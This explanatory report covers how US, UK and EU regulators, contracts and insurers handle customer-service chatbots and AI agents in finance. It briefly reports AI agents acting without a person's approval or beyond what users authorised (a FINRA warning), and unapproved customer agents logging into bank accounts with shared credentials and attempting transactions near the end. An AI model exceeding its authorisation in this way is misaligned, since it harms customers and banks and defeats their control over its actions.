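The bureau has had no permanent director for most of this period. Vought's term as acting director ended on 1 August 2026, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, took over (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). In June, President Trump had named Brian Johnson, a former deputy director, for the permanent post. The Senate Banking Committee sent the nomination to the full Senate in September on a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). It was still pending in early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged senators to confirm Johnson (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026).

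The CFPB could shrink further once the Senate confirms a permanent director. In July a federal judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union that puts mass layoffs on hold until then (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

The bureau has done little enforcement in the meantime. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*, an Associated Press report (Sweet, 2026), described it as largely inoperable since Trump's return to office. According to ProPublica's *The Trump Administration's Plan for Protecting Consumers*, it has brought one enforcement action in that time, which ended with a $1 penalty, and has dismissed or resolved dozens of cases from earlier administrations. A current staff member told ProPublica that examiners now get three weeks for an examination that used to take eight, and are no longer allowed to look at a company's source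 data, only at the company's own findings. For a chatbot, that could mean examiners read the bank's summary of its test results without seeing the conversations.

The bureau is also making less information public. Starting in May 2026, it removed thousands of pages from its website, including all 35 issues of *Supervisory Highlights*, its anonymised reports of examiners' findings, according to Ncontracts' *July 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026). It has also announced that its public complaint database will no longer include customers' accounts of what went wrong. The 2023 study took its examples of doom loops from those accounts, so nobody outside the bureau could easily repeat that part of the study on newer complaints.

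### Block and Bilt

Two matters come up most often when people discuss enforcement and automated customer service. Neither produced a finding about a chatbot.

The first concerned Block, the company behind the payment app Cash App. On 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the CFPB ordered Block to pay up to $120 million to customers and a penalty of $55 million. The bureau found that Block had investigated fraud reports poorly and had made it hard for customers to get help. At one time, the telephone number on the Cash App card led only to a recorded message. The order required Block to provide live customer service around the clock, which is why people cite it in discussions of chatbots. But the case was about fraud and missing staff, and the order bound only Block. Block agreed to it, so no court tested whether the law requires a human option in general. The bureau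 has since dropped or settled many older cases, so anyone relying on the order should check that it is still in force.

The second matter concerns Bilt, which offers credit cards that customers can use to pay rent and mortgages. In February 2026 it moved its cards from Wells Fargo to new partners, and some customers found that Bilt had taken rent money from their accounts without passing it to the landlord. Complaints to the CFPB about Bilt rose by 1,300% that month, according to a letter to the company from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren wrote that customers seeking support first met an AI chatbot that could not give basic help and offered no workable way to reach a person. Others had waited days in a queue, although Bilt advertised help at all hours. Bilt's chief executive had already conceded in an annual letter that its service had fallen short, and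 a chart in the letter suggested that only about half of members were getting a reply on time at the end of February.

There is less evidence about the chatbot itself than the number of letters suggests. Warren's footnotes for the chatbot passage mostly lead back to Protect Borrowers (2026), a consumer group that wrote to the CFPB in March asking for supervision and, where appropriate, public enforcement. ProPublica independently found complaints in the CFPB's files that Bilt's AI support had given "completely wrong" information. Warren also asked Bilt for monthly figures on how many requests the chatbot had resolved, how many it had passed to staff and how long those customers had waited. Those figures could show how much of the trouble came from the chatbot and how much from a shortage of staff.

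*The CFPB Works To Ensure Bilt Consumers Are Made Whole*, a short statement by the bureau, says that officials met Bilt and told it to ensure full redress. Bilt offered to refund overdraft, late and insufficient-funds fees that the move had caused, and more than 500 newly identified customers were to get their money by 4 June. The bureau presented this as a model of its new enforcement principles (actual harm, due process, collaboration and efficiency) and contrasted it with a long investigation that might have delayed redress for years. The statement does not mention chatbots. Some summaries list poor chatbot service among the errors the bureau was working to resolve, but that detail comes from the complaints.

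The bureau's argument about speed has some merit. Customers who had paid a late fee in February got it back within months, whereas a lawsuit could have taken far longer. But nobody outside Bilt seems to have established why the payments failed. Payments Dive, a trade news site, reported that Bilt said it had resolved all outstanding issues from the February move. In mid-July Vought described the matter to Congress as a success, and about two weeks later nearly 1,900 Bilt customers received mistaken notices from a debt collector, according to ProPublica. Bilt blamed the second failure on an earlier version of its card, so the two may have had different causes. A former CFPB section chief told ProPublica that the bureau's usual examination, which looks for the root cause and questions the company's suppliers, might have caught the second problem sooner.

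### State attorneys general

Section 1042 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets a state attorney general sue to enforce the Consumer Financial Protection Act, including its ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The state must normally send the CFPB a copy of its complaint first, but does not need the bureau's permission. Bilt is not a bank, so a state could have used the full power against it.

National banks, which hold a federal charter, are a large exception. A state can use section 1042 to enforce CFPB rules against them, but not the Act itself. Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citibank, U.S. Bank and Capital One are all national banks, so this limit applies to the banks behind most of the chatbots that the bureau described in 2023. The ban on deception is in the Act, so a state cannot use section 1042 to sue a national bank for deception when its chatbot explains a fee wrongly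 to a customer. If the chatbot ignores an error notice, the bank may have broken a CFPB rule, and NCLC argues that the state can then sue.

The bureau disagrees with that argument. Three days after the mass withdrawal, it formally rescinded its 2022 rule on state powers, this time giving reasons. It now says states can use the Act to enforce only the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, not the other federal consumer statutes, such as those on electronic payments and debt collection. Combined with the limit for national banks, this reading would leave states almost nothing to enforce against the largest banks under section 1042. The bureau also objects to a state suing a firm that the bureau is already suing. A federal appeals court ruled the other way on that point in *Pennsylvania v. Navient* (2020), and NCLC notes that the bureau did not discuss the ruling. Neither the old reading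 nor the new one binds a court, so the question about national banks remains open.

States can also use their own consumer-protection laws, although federal law overrides some of these for national banks. New Jersey's attorney general has warned businesses that the state's Consumer Fraud Act already covers hidden and misleading fees, and Ncontracts sees the warning as part of a wider move by states into areas the CFPB has left. A chatbot's wrong answer about a $35 fee could fall under such a law.

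Who can act therefore depends heavily on what kind of firm runs the chatbot:

| Firm | Federal or national authority | What a state can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| National bank with over $10 billion in assets | CFPB; Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | CFPB rules (how many is disputed); state law that federal law does not override |
| State-chartered bank with over $10 billion | CFPB; Federal Reserve or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | The Act, CFPB rules and state law |
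| Smaller bank | OCC, Federal Reserve or FDIC, depending on its charter | As for a larger bank with the same charter |
| Payment app, card company or lender that is not a bank | CFPB; Federal Trade Commission | The Act, CFPB rules and state law |
| Broker | Securities and Exchange Commission; FINRA | State securities law |
| Insurer | Little federal oversight | State insurance law |

### What bank and broker examiners ask

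Reuters reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations. They asked about controls, protection of client data, suppliers and their subcontractors, and plans for handling a failure. They also asked whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its permitted limits, and whether the bank could switch it off. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that the questions were meant only to improve the regulators' understanding.

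The reported questions are mostly about the safety of the bank. None of them covers how often a chatbot's answers are right or how a customer reaches a person, so a chatbot could pass them all and still tell customers the wrong fee. The banking regulators can examine those things too, especially at smaller banks, where they enforce federal consumer law instead of the CFPB. In April 2026 the OCC said that it, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC planned to ask the public for information on how banks manage the risks of their models, including generative AI and AI agents. A request for information creates no duties, but it is often the first step towards guidance.

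FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates US brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In a June 2024 notice, it reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, including tools bought from a supplier. FINRA treats a chatbot's message to an investor as the broker's own communication, so the message must be fair and balanced and the broker must supervise it. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without a person's approval or go beyond what the user had authorised, and that their many steps could be hard to trace afterwards. It suggested that brokers keep logs of prompts and outputs, which for a customer chatbot would include any conversation that an investor later complains about.

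## What the UK regulator expects of firms and their senior managers

In the United Kingdom, the FCA regulates how banks, lenders, insurers, payment firms and brokers treat their customers, whereas in the United States a firm's legal form largely decides which authority can act when its chatbot misleads a customer. UK firms therefore argue less about who can act than about how much the regulator expects. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the FCA has no AI-specific rules and does not intend to make any. It relies on two sets of rules that predate ChatGPT: the Consumer Duty, which binds the firm, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of the firm's business.

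### The Consumer Duty

The Duty took effect in July 2023 for products on sale at the time. Its central requirement is that a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must also act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

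The FCA judges a firm by what could reasonably be expected of "a prudent firm carrying on the same activity", as the rule is worded in a June amending instrument (FCA, 2026). This standard is close to the reasonable care that the tribunal looked for in Moffatt v. Air Canada. One wrong answer does not prove a breach, but a bank that never tested its chatbot on obvious questions before launch would struggle to show that it had been prudent. The definition of a retail customer includes prospective customers, so the Duty covers a chatbot on a public website that answers someone who is only comparing mortgages.

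Customers cannot sue a firm for breaking the Duty. The FCA enforces it, and the Financial Ombudsman Service takes the FCA's rules into account.

Under the products and services outcome, a firm must identify the customers a service is for and check that it meets their needs. A chatbot is part of the service that comes with an account, so the bank should decide which customers and questions it suits before making it the main point of contact. The accounting firm PwC adds in *Scaling customer-facing AI* that firms should assess whether personalisation could exclude some groups. Tuahene (2026) reports in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* that, in a review the FCA published in July 2026, many firms asked how they adapted products for vulnerable customers instead described how they identified them. A chatbot could easily repeat this failing by recognising the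 word "bereaved" and then carrying on with the standard script.

Price and value gets less attention in discussions of chatbots. The price of a product must be reasonable for what the customer gets, including support. If a bank replaces telephone staff with a chatbot and keeps its account fee the same, it should be able to explain why the account is still fair value. Round-the-clock service would be a decent reason if the chatbot actually solves problems at night.

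### Consumer understanding

A firm must give customers the information they need, in a form they are likely to understand, and early enough to use in a decision. This is a harder test than accuracy. Suppose the chatbot had correctly told the mortgage borrower in the earlier example that a charge of 3% of the outstanding balance applies if she leaves before the fixed period ends. She might still not realise that leaving would cost her £4,500.

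The FCA has reason to expect this. Forvis Mazars' *FCA consumer understanding* notes that the regulator's 2024 Financial Lives survey found low confidence in everyday numeracy and poor understanding of products. A better answer would give the charge in pounds and the date it ends. A chatbot without access to her account can't work out the figure, so it should tell her that and point her to the page or person that can.

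Firms must also test their communications where appropriate and monitor how well they work. A bank can easily test a standard letter by showing it to fifty customers and asking each of them what they would do next. A chatbot that uses a language model writes a new answer each time, so the bank can't test every answer in advance. But it can collect a few dozen of the chatbot's answers on a subject such as early repayment, show them to real customers and count how many reach the right conclusion. An accuracy check by the bank's own staff would not show whether customers understand the answers, because staff already know what an early-repayment charge is.

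The FCA returned to the consumer understanding outcome in March 2026, after surveying 38 firms. Its *Consumer understanding* applies to any firm whose communications or customer journeys affect how customers understand information and make decisions, which plainly includes chatbots. Firms may test in proportion to their size, but the FCA expects good outcomes from all of them. A small lender that buys the same chatbot as a large bank can test it on fewer customers, but it still has to test it.

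In one-to-one conversations, the firm must also, where appropriate, tailor what it tells the customer and ask whether she understands, especially when the information prompts a decision. The FCA probably had telephone calls and branch meetings in mind, but a chat window is also one-to-one for the customer, and a firm would be unwise to assume that the rule doesn't cover chatbots. A chatbot can ask "Do you understand?" every time, but people tend to say yes even when they don't. It would do more good to state the consequence, for example that repaying this month will cost her £4,500, and ask whether she still wants to go ahead.

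### Consumer support

Under the Consumer Duty, a firm's support must meet customers' needs and must not put unreasonable barriers in their way when they want to use a product, switch, complain or leave. A doom loop, in which a chatbot sends customers round in circles without resolving their problem, is an obvious example. The Duty does not give every customer an express right to a human, and a firm may choose its channels. But if the chatbot can't deal with a problem and the customer has no other route, the choice of channel becomes an unreasonable barrier. A firm would also risk breaching the Duty if its chatbot could arrange a loan in five minutes but put customers in a doom loop when they tried to close one.

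Firms must build enough friction into their processes for customers to understand their options and the risks. This matters more as chatbots become able to act for customers. An AI agent that repaid the borrower's mortgage just because she said "I want to leave" would have been fast and convenient, but it would have cost her £4,500 before she knew there was a charge.

The FCA calls customers vulnerable when their personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm doesn't take enough care. Poor health, bereavement, job loss or difficulty with numbers can make someone vulnerable. Many people in these positions would never call themselves vulnerable, and they mention their circumstances in passing. A borrower asking about the charge for leaving her mortgage might add that she needs to leave because her hours have been cut. A chatbot tuned to answer questions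 about charges will address only the charge, while a trained member of staff would more likely notice the cut in hours and ask whether she is worried about the payments.

The ombudsman service shares this concern. In its response to an FCA review of AI, it warned that rigid or opaque systems risk overlooking complex or unusual vulnerabilities, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI*. PwC recommends that firms define triggers for passing a conversation to a person, but these are hard to choose. A list of words such as "debt" or "died" misses a customer who says only that their hours have been cut, while a language model told to look for any sign of hardship may flag many people who are simply asking about overdrafts.

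The FCA's examples from ordinary customer service apply fairly directly to chatbots. Stevens, who works for the charity Money and Mental Health, contrasts two cases. In the first, a bank quickly recognised that a customer's mental health was linked to their spending, adapted to their communication needs, and did not make them repeat their story. In the second, from an FCA review, a firm introduced a LiveChat service after seeing that customers struggled to get help, but it still passed them from one adviser to another. A firm that adds a chatbot may believe it has made the same kind of improvement, but customers who have to explain themselves to the chatbot and then again to a clerk would not see it that way.

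### Evidence of good outcomes

A firm must monitor the outcomes its customers get and check whether some groups do worse than others. Its board or equivalent body must review the results at least once a year. An AI policy or a certificate from the supplier does not meet these requirements, because neither shows customers' outcomes.

The FCA has repeatedly found firms weak at monitoring customer outcomes. Its *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* lists effective use of data to monitor outcomes as good practice, but credits only a small number of firms with it. The FCA returned to monitoring in July 2026 with a survey of 56 firms. *FCA Points to Account Closures and Affiliate Cuts* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that the regulator's examples of good practice included a provider of high-risk products that closed the accounts of customers who had borrowed money to trade.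 The example is useful because the firm acted on its data, at some cost to itself.

Firms usually have the containment rate to hand, which is the share of conversations that end without a handover to staff, but it is nearly useless as evidence of good outcomes. Suppose a bank's chatbot has 10,000 conversations about early repayment in a year and 9,000 end without a handover, giving a containment rate of 90%. If the bank reads 300 of those 9,000 and finds a wrong figure in six, the error rate is 2%, and about 180 customers have probably had the wrong figure. Some of them will have acted on it. The same sample might show that customers with a recorded vulnerability gave up twice as often as everyone else, a difference that would not be visible in an average.

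Software can reduce the time staff spend reading conversations. *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*, by the law firm Linklaters, mentions AI review of call recordings as good practice, and the method would suit chat transcripts even better because nobody has to transcribe them. But if the reviewing model and the chatbot both misread the same clause of the mortgage terms, the mistake will pass review, so staff still need to check a sample by hand.

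Firms also need evidence about the documents their chatbots use. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA treats the quality of an AI system's data as a core conduct risk, not a technical matter to leave to engineers. If a bank's chatbot retrieves documents to answer questions, somebody at the bank should therefore be able to show which fee schedule it was searching on the day the borrower asked.

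### What a senior manager must be able to show

The Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and has covered nearly all FCA-regulated firms since the end of 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of the parts of the business she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those parts, the regulator can act against her as well as the firm, with a fine, public censure or a ban from the industry.

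To hold a senior manager personally liable for a breach, the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent or stop the breach. It considers what she knew, or ought to have known, at the time. A chatbot can therefore put the bank in breach even if the executive in charge of it did nothing wrong.

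This test is awkward for an executive who buys a chatbot built on a language model. The supplier will not usually let the firm inspect the model, and may later replace it with a newer version. Even with access, nobody could reliably explain from the model's inner workings why it wrote 1% instead of 3%. According to WilmerHale's summary of the FCA's position, AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even where the firm has outsourced the system.

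Holding a senior manager responsible for a chatbot's mistakes is less unfair than it sounds, because her legal responsibility depends on the steps she took, not on whether she understands the technology. She can't see into a call-centre clerk's mind either, but she makes sure that somebody trains the clerk, limits what the clerk may promise, listens to a sample of calls and acts on complaints. Each of these controls has an equivalent for a chatbot. A chatbot needs more checking than a clerk because one mistake can reach more customers and its behaviour can change overnight.

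The nearest precedent involves a banking platform rather than a chatbot. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by Sabis, a company in the same group, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised Sabis properly, and that TSB had not obtained sufficient assurance that Sabis was ready. He could be at fault for this without having written the software or understood all of it.

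Two banks might buy the same chatbot but oversee it differently. At one, the responsible executive accepts the supplier's report that it answers 98% of banking questions correctly. At the other, the executive has her staff test it with 500 questions about the bank's own products, learns that it often gets early-repayment charges wrong, and has it send those questions to a calculator or a person. She also asks to see its errors every month and keeps the power to switch it off. If both chatbots told a customer something false about overdrafts a year later, she could show the regulator how she had tested and monitored hers, while the first executive would have only the supplier's figure, based on questions the bank's customers may never ask.

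It also matters that one person is responsible for the chatbot. Chatbots involve technology, customer service and compliance, so the head of each can easily assume that another is checking the answers. In TSB's case, the regulator could at least identify who was responsible for the supplier.

### The argument over clarity

The regime doesn't specify how many test questions are enough or how low the error rate must be. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, took up this lack of detail in a report on AI in financial services. The committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that it said exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. It recommended that by the end of 2026 the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance on how existing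 consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance it expects senior managers to have when AI could cause harm. The recommendation has no legal force, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says such reports add to the pressure on the regulators.

The FCA had already put its case to the Committee in oral evidence in late 2025. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) says the FCA aims to balance promoting innovation with protecting consumers and financial stability. The argument for using existing rules is that they concern results. A customer stuck in a chatbot's doom loop has received poor support whether the chatbot follows a script or runs on a language model, and a rule written specifically for the chatbots of 2024 would not have covered the AI agents of 2026.

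This argument is persuasive for firms but weaker for individuals, who face a personal penalty and can fairly expect to know beforehand roughly how much they must do to avoid it. Unclear expectations may also harm customers if cautious executives keep a bad scripted chatbot because it seems safer for their careers.

The industry doesn't agree on the remedy. In its response, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, TheCityUK, which represents the financial sector, asks for targeted clarity on how the Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to particular uses of AI, especially where the supply chain includes unregulated technology companies. Some of its members wanted illustrative, non-binding scenarios. Others thought the FCA should clarify only where there was evidence of a defined problem, presumably because examples tend to become rules in practice.

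### The Mills Review

TheCityUK was responding to the Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 to consider the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. Its questions included whether the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime remained fit for purpose, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. The report came out in July, and Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) discussed it alongside the MPs' criticism of regulators.

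The Mills Review made seven recommendations and left both regimes unchanged. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected clarification of how the regimes would apply to autonomous AI. It also reported that within three to six months the FCA would review its perimeter, the boundary between activities it regulates and those it doesn't.

The "autonomy spectrum" is the part of the Mills Review that bears most on senior managers. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes its five roles for the human. In the first three, the person is an operator who uses AI as a tool, a collaborator who plans and acts alongside it, or a consultant to whom the AI recommends options. In the last two, people only set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee results. If a clerk reads a suggested answer and sends it, a manager can ask the clerk why.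 When the chatbot replies directly, the decision to examine is the one somebody made months earlier when setting its limits, and a "reasonable steps" file has to record it.

### The October 2026 examples

The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026, within the Committee's deadline. It sets out good practice and areas for improvement, gathered from talks with industry, the FCA's supervision of firms and its own testing schemes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The first is especially relevant to chatbots, since an automated service is most likely to go wrong unnoticed in its treatment of vulnerable customers.

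*FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026), an article in the insurance trade press, reports that the FCA sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers. This warning directly concerns customer contact, and it probably applies to an executive who has accepted a supplier's accuracy score without checking it.

On the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). Latham & Watkins interpreted the speech as showing that the regulator was building the Mills recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that there are six recommendations. The FCA issued a separate statement on AI agents in November.

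Lawyers disagree about whether the October guidance answers the Committee. Latham & Watkins treats it as workable, and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the good and poor practices and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. In the opinion article *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Rundle (2026), a partner at BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects and describes an accountability gap for senior management.

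The guidance does respond to the Committee's first request, which was to explain how consumer protection rules apply to AI. Examples are a sensible way to explain a duty about outcomes, and FOW (2026) reported that in June the FCA had told firms it was discussing governance, model testing, customer outcomes and explainability with them for this purpose. On assurance, Rundle's argument is stronger. The Committee asked how much assurance is enough, but a collection of other firms' practices mostly shows what kinds of steps to take. An executive can learn from it that she should test the chatbot herself, but not whether 500 test questions would satisfy the FCA or whether a 2% error rate on mortgage charges is a reason to switch the chatbot off.

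The FCA could fairly reply that no single number would be right, because a wrong branch opening time and a wrong early-repayment charge cause very different harm, and that executives would stop improving once they met any number it published. But it could still describe, for one realistic chatbot, what a reasonable executive would have seen before launch, what she would see each month, and which findings should have made her act. Tribunals could also judge a manager's conduct against that example.

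Enforcement may supply the missing detail first. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to act on AI failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. Lawyers stand to gain from predicting this, and there is no well-known case yet of the FCA penalising a senior manager over a chatbot. If it does, the published decision will show which steps the regulator thought were missing, which the Committee wanted executives to know beforehand.

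## Dividing responsibility with suppliers and with customers' own AI agents

A firm that buys its chatbot has the same duties to customers and regulators as one that builds its own. The supplier contract only settles which company pays for a mistake, and it often leaves most of the cost with the firm. Since autumn 2026, banks have had a similar argument over who pays for mistakes with their own customers, some of whom now use AI agents to do their banking.

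### Why the duty stays with the firm

In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with third parties. Under this guidance, a bank that uses a supplier remains just as responsible for operating safely and complying with the law, including consumer-protection law. The bank should check the supplier before signing, negotiate suitable terms, monitor the service and plan how to end the relationship. The guidance has no legal force, but examiners work from it. The federal banking agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, according to Pape (*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). But the 2023 guidance covers the relationship with the supplier, whatever the technology, so a bank would be unwise to assume that an AI agent it buys is exempt.

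US regulators can also pursue some suppliers directly. The federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices covers companies that provide a material service to a consumer-finance firm, and a supplier whose chatbot answers that firm's customers would probably be covered.

In the UK, a firm that outsources a critical or important function remains fully responsible under the FCA's rules. The FCA's November 2026 statement on AI agents applies the same principle whether a firm builds the system or buys it, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* describes two more sets of rules that the FCA relies on for AI, one on operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running) and a newer one on critical third parties. Under the newer rules, the Treasury can place a supplier that much of the financial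 sector depends on under the regulators' direct oversight, but the firms that use the supplier keep their own duties. Canada's banking regulator takes the same position in its guideline on third-party risk.

The EU goes furthest, because it prescribes part of the contract. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms remain fully responsible for their legal obligations when they buy technology services. Every contract for these services must describe the service, state where the supplier will process data, and require the supplier to help during an incident and cooperate with regulators. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set precise performance targets, require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service, and let the firm and its regulator inspect and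 audit the supplier. A chatbot that customers must use to block a stolen card might meet this threshold, while one that only gives branch opening times is unlikely to.

This gives European banks a bargaining advantage. US regulators recommend that banks get audit rights from a large AI company, whereas a German bank can say that it is not allowed to sign a contract for a critical function without them.

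### What a contract recovers: a worked example

Three contract terms determine how much money the firm can recover from the supplier. A warranty is the supplier's promise about how the product will perform, and the firm can claim damages if the supplier breaks it. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse particular losses, typically those from other people's claims against the firm. A liability cap limits the total the supplier will pay, often to a year's fees.

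Suppose a US bank's chatbot tells people that a savings account has no monthly fee, when the fee is $12. By the time the bank notices, 4,000 customers have opened the account because of that answer and paid the fee for five months, or $60 each. Refunding them costs $240,000. To find them, staff read 30,000 conversations about savings accounts at four minutes each, which takes 2,000 hours and costs $90,000 at $45 an hour. The supplier's contract caps its liability at $100,000, so the bank pays at least $230,000 of the $330,000 total, or about 70%.

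The bank may not recover even the $100,000. In many software warranties, the supplier promises only that the product will work substantially as its documentation describes, and the documentation for a chatbot built on a language model probably includes a warning that it makes mistakes. If the chatbot retrieved an old fee schedule that the bank had forgotten to remove, the supplier will say that the chatbot worked perfectly. The indemnity may not help either, because it usually covers claims by third parties, and this bank paid its customers before any of them claimed. The supplier might also call the $90,000 review an indirect loss, which many contracts exclude.

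Better drafting can fix much of this. The contract can treat the bank's reasonable refunds to customers, and the cost of finding those customers, as direct losses with a separate, higher cap. It can also replace the vague warranty with a maximum error rate on an agreed set of questions about the bank's own products. The contract must then specify who keeps the documents up to date, since the supplier will not accept responsibility for a fee schedule it doesn't control.

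A cap of $330,000 would cover everything, but the supplier has reasons to resist. If the bank pays $100,000 a year, one mistake would cost the supplier more than three years' revenue from that customer. If the supplier sells the same chatbot to 40 banks, one bad update could bring 40 such claims at once, or $13.2 million. The supplier may also rent its language model from a much larger company whose standard terms limit what that company will pay, so the supplier can't pass the loss on. A small supplier that accepts a very high cap may go bankrupt, and the bank then wouldn't be paid.

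This is why the clauses that don't mention money can matter more than the cap. First, the bank needs the conversations. If the supplier deletes them after 30 days, the bank might know from its account records that 20,000 people opened the account during those months, but not which of them had asked the chatbot. Refunding all 20,000 would cost $1.2 million, five times what the bank owed. The contract should give the bank its own copy of the logs, including the passages the chatbot retrieved and the version of the model that answered.

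Notice of model changes helps to prevent the loss. If the wrong answers began the night the supplier replaced the model with a newer version, 30 days' notice would have let the bank test the new version with its own questions about fees. A right to stay on the old version for a few months would have let the bank keep using it if the new one failed.

To use its audit right, the bank needs the supplier's test results, incident reports, a list of subcontractors and a chance to run its own tests, but rarely a visit to a data centre. A senior manager who has to show that she took reasonable steps will need the same material.

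### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could make a supplier liable for a defective chatbot, but a bank that puts its own name on the chatbot might count as the manufacturer itself. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, and contract terms cannot exclude this liability. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

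However, the directive does not cover most of what goes wrong in banking. It compensates people for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from any of these, does not trigger liability by itself. The $60 in fees and an unexpected early-repayment charge are both pure economic loss. A customer could recover lost earnings if a chatbot's conduct made her medically ill, because the loss would follow from an injury, but such cases will be rare. Other customers will need to rely on national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. Firms can't use the directive against a supplier either, since only natural persons can claim.

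The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI under national law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### What insurers cover

General liability insurance, the policy most businesses hold, mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would have done little for the savings-account mistake anyway. The more relevant policy is professional indemnity (called errors and omissions in the US), which covers financial loss from a firm's poor service. Many of these policies do not mention AI, so the firm may assume a chatbot's mistake is covered like a clerk's without being able to confirm it until it makes a claim.

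Some insurers have been removing that ambiguity by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard forms that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time. WR Berkley's wording applied to any actual or alleged use of AI and was meant for professional liability as well. Like the supplier with 40 banks, insurers can pay for one company's mistake but worry that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

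Others sell cover made for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that underperform, including chatbots. The Financial Times reported that the policy pays only if performance drops well below its starting level, for example from 95% of answers correct to 85%. That protects a firm whose chatbot gets worse in general, but a single wrong fee, repeated to everyone who asks about one account, might change the overall figure too little to trigger a payout.

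Even if a large bank's policy covers AI, the deductible may be well above $230,000, in which case the bank bears the whole loss. Policies also tend to cover claims made against the firm, so a firm should ask its insurer before it refunds customers who haven't complained. The FCA forbids UK firms to insure themselves against its fines.

### Customers who bring their own agents

The Mills Review, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, expected people to delegate more of their finances to AI that acts for them and said demand was already emerging. By October 2026 large US banks were finding such agents, which they had not approved, inside customers' accounts. An Axios reporter told CBS News for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given the agent their username and password, which breaches the banks'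 terms.

Banks struggle to tell a customer's AI agent from the customer, because both log in with the same details. Some agents had tried to make transactions and some had phoned the bank, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, which relays the Axios report. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were blocking agents and changing their terms. The banks may not want to keep agents out forever. Beliūnas (2026) notes in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping Meta design an official way for them to get access.

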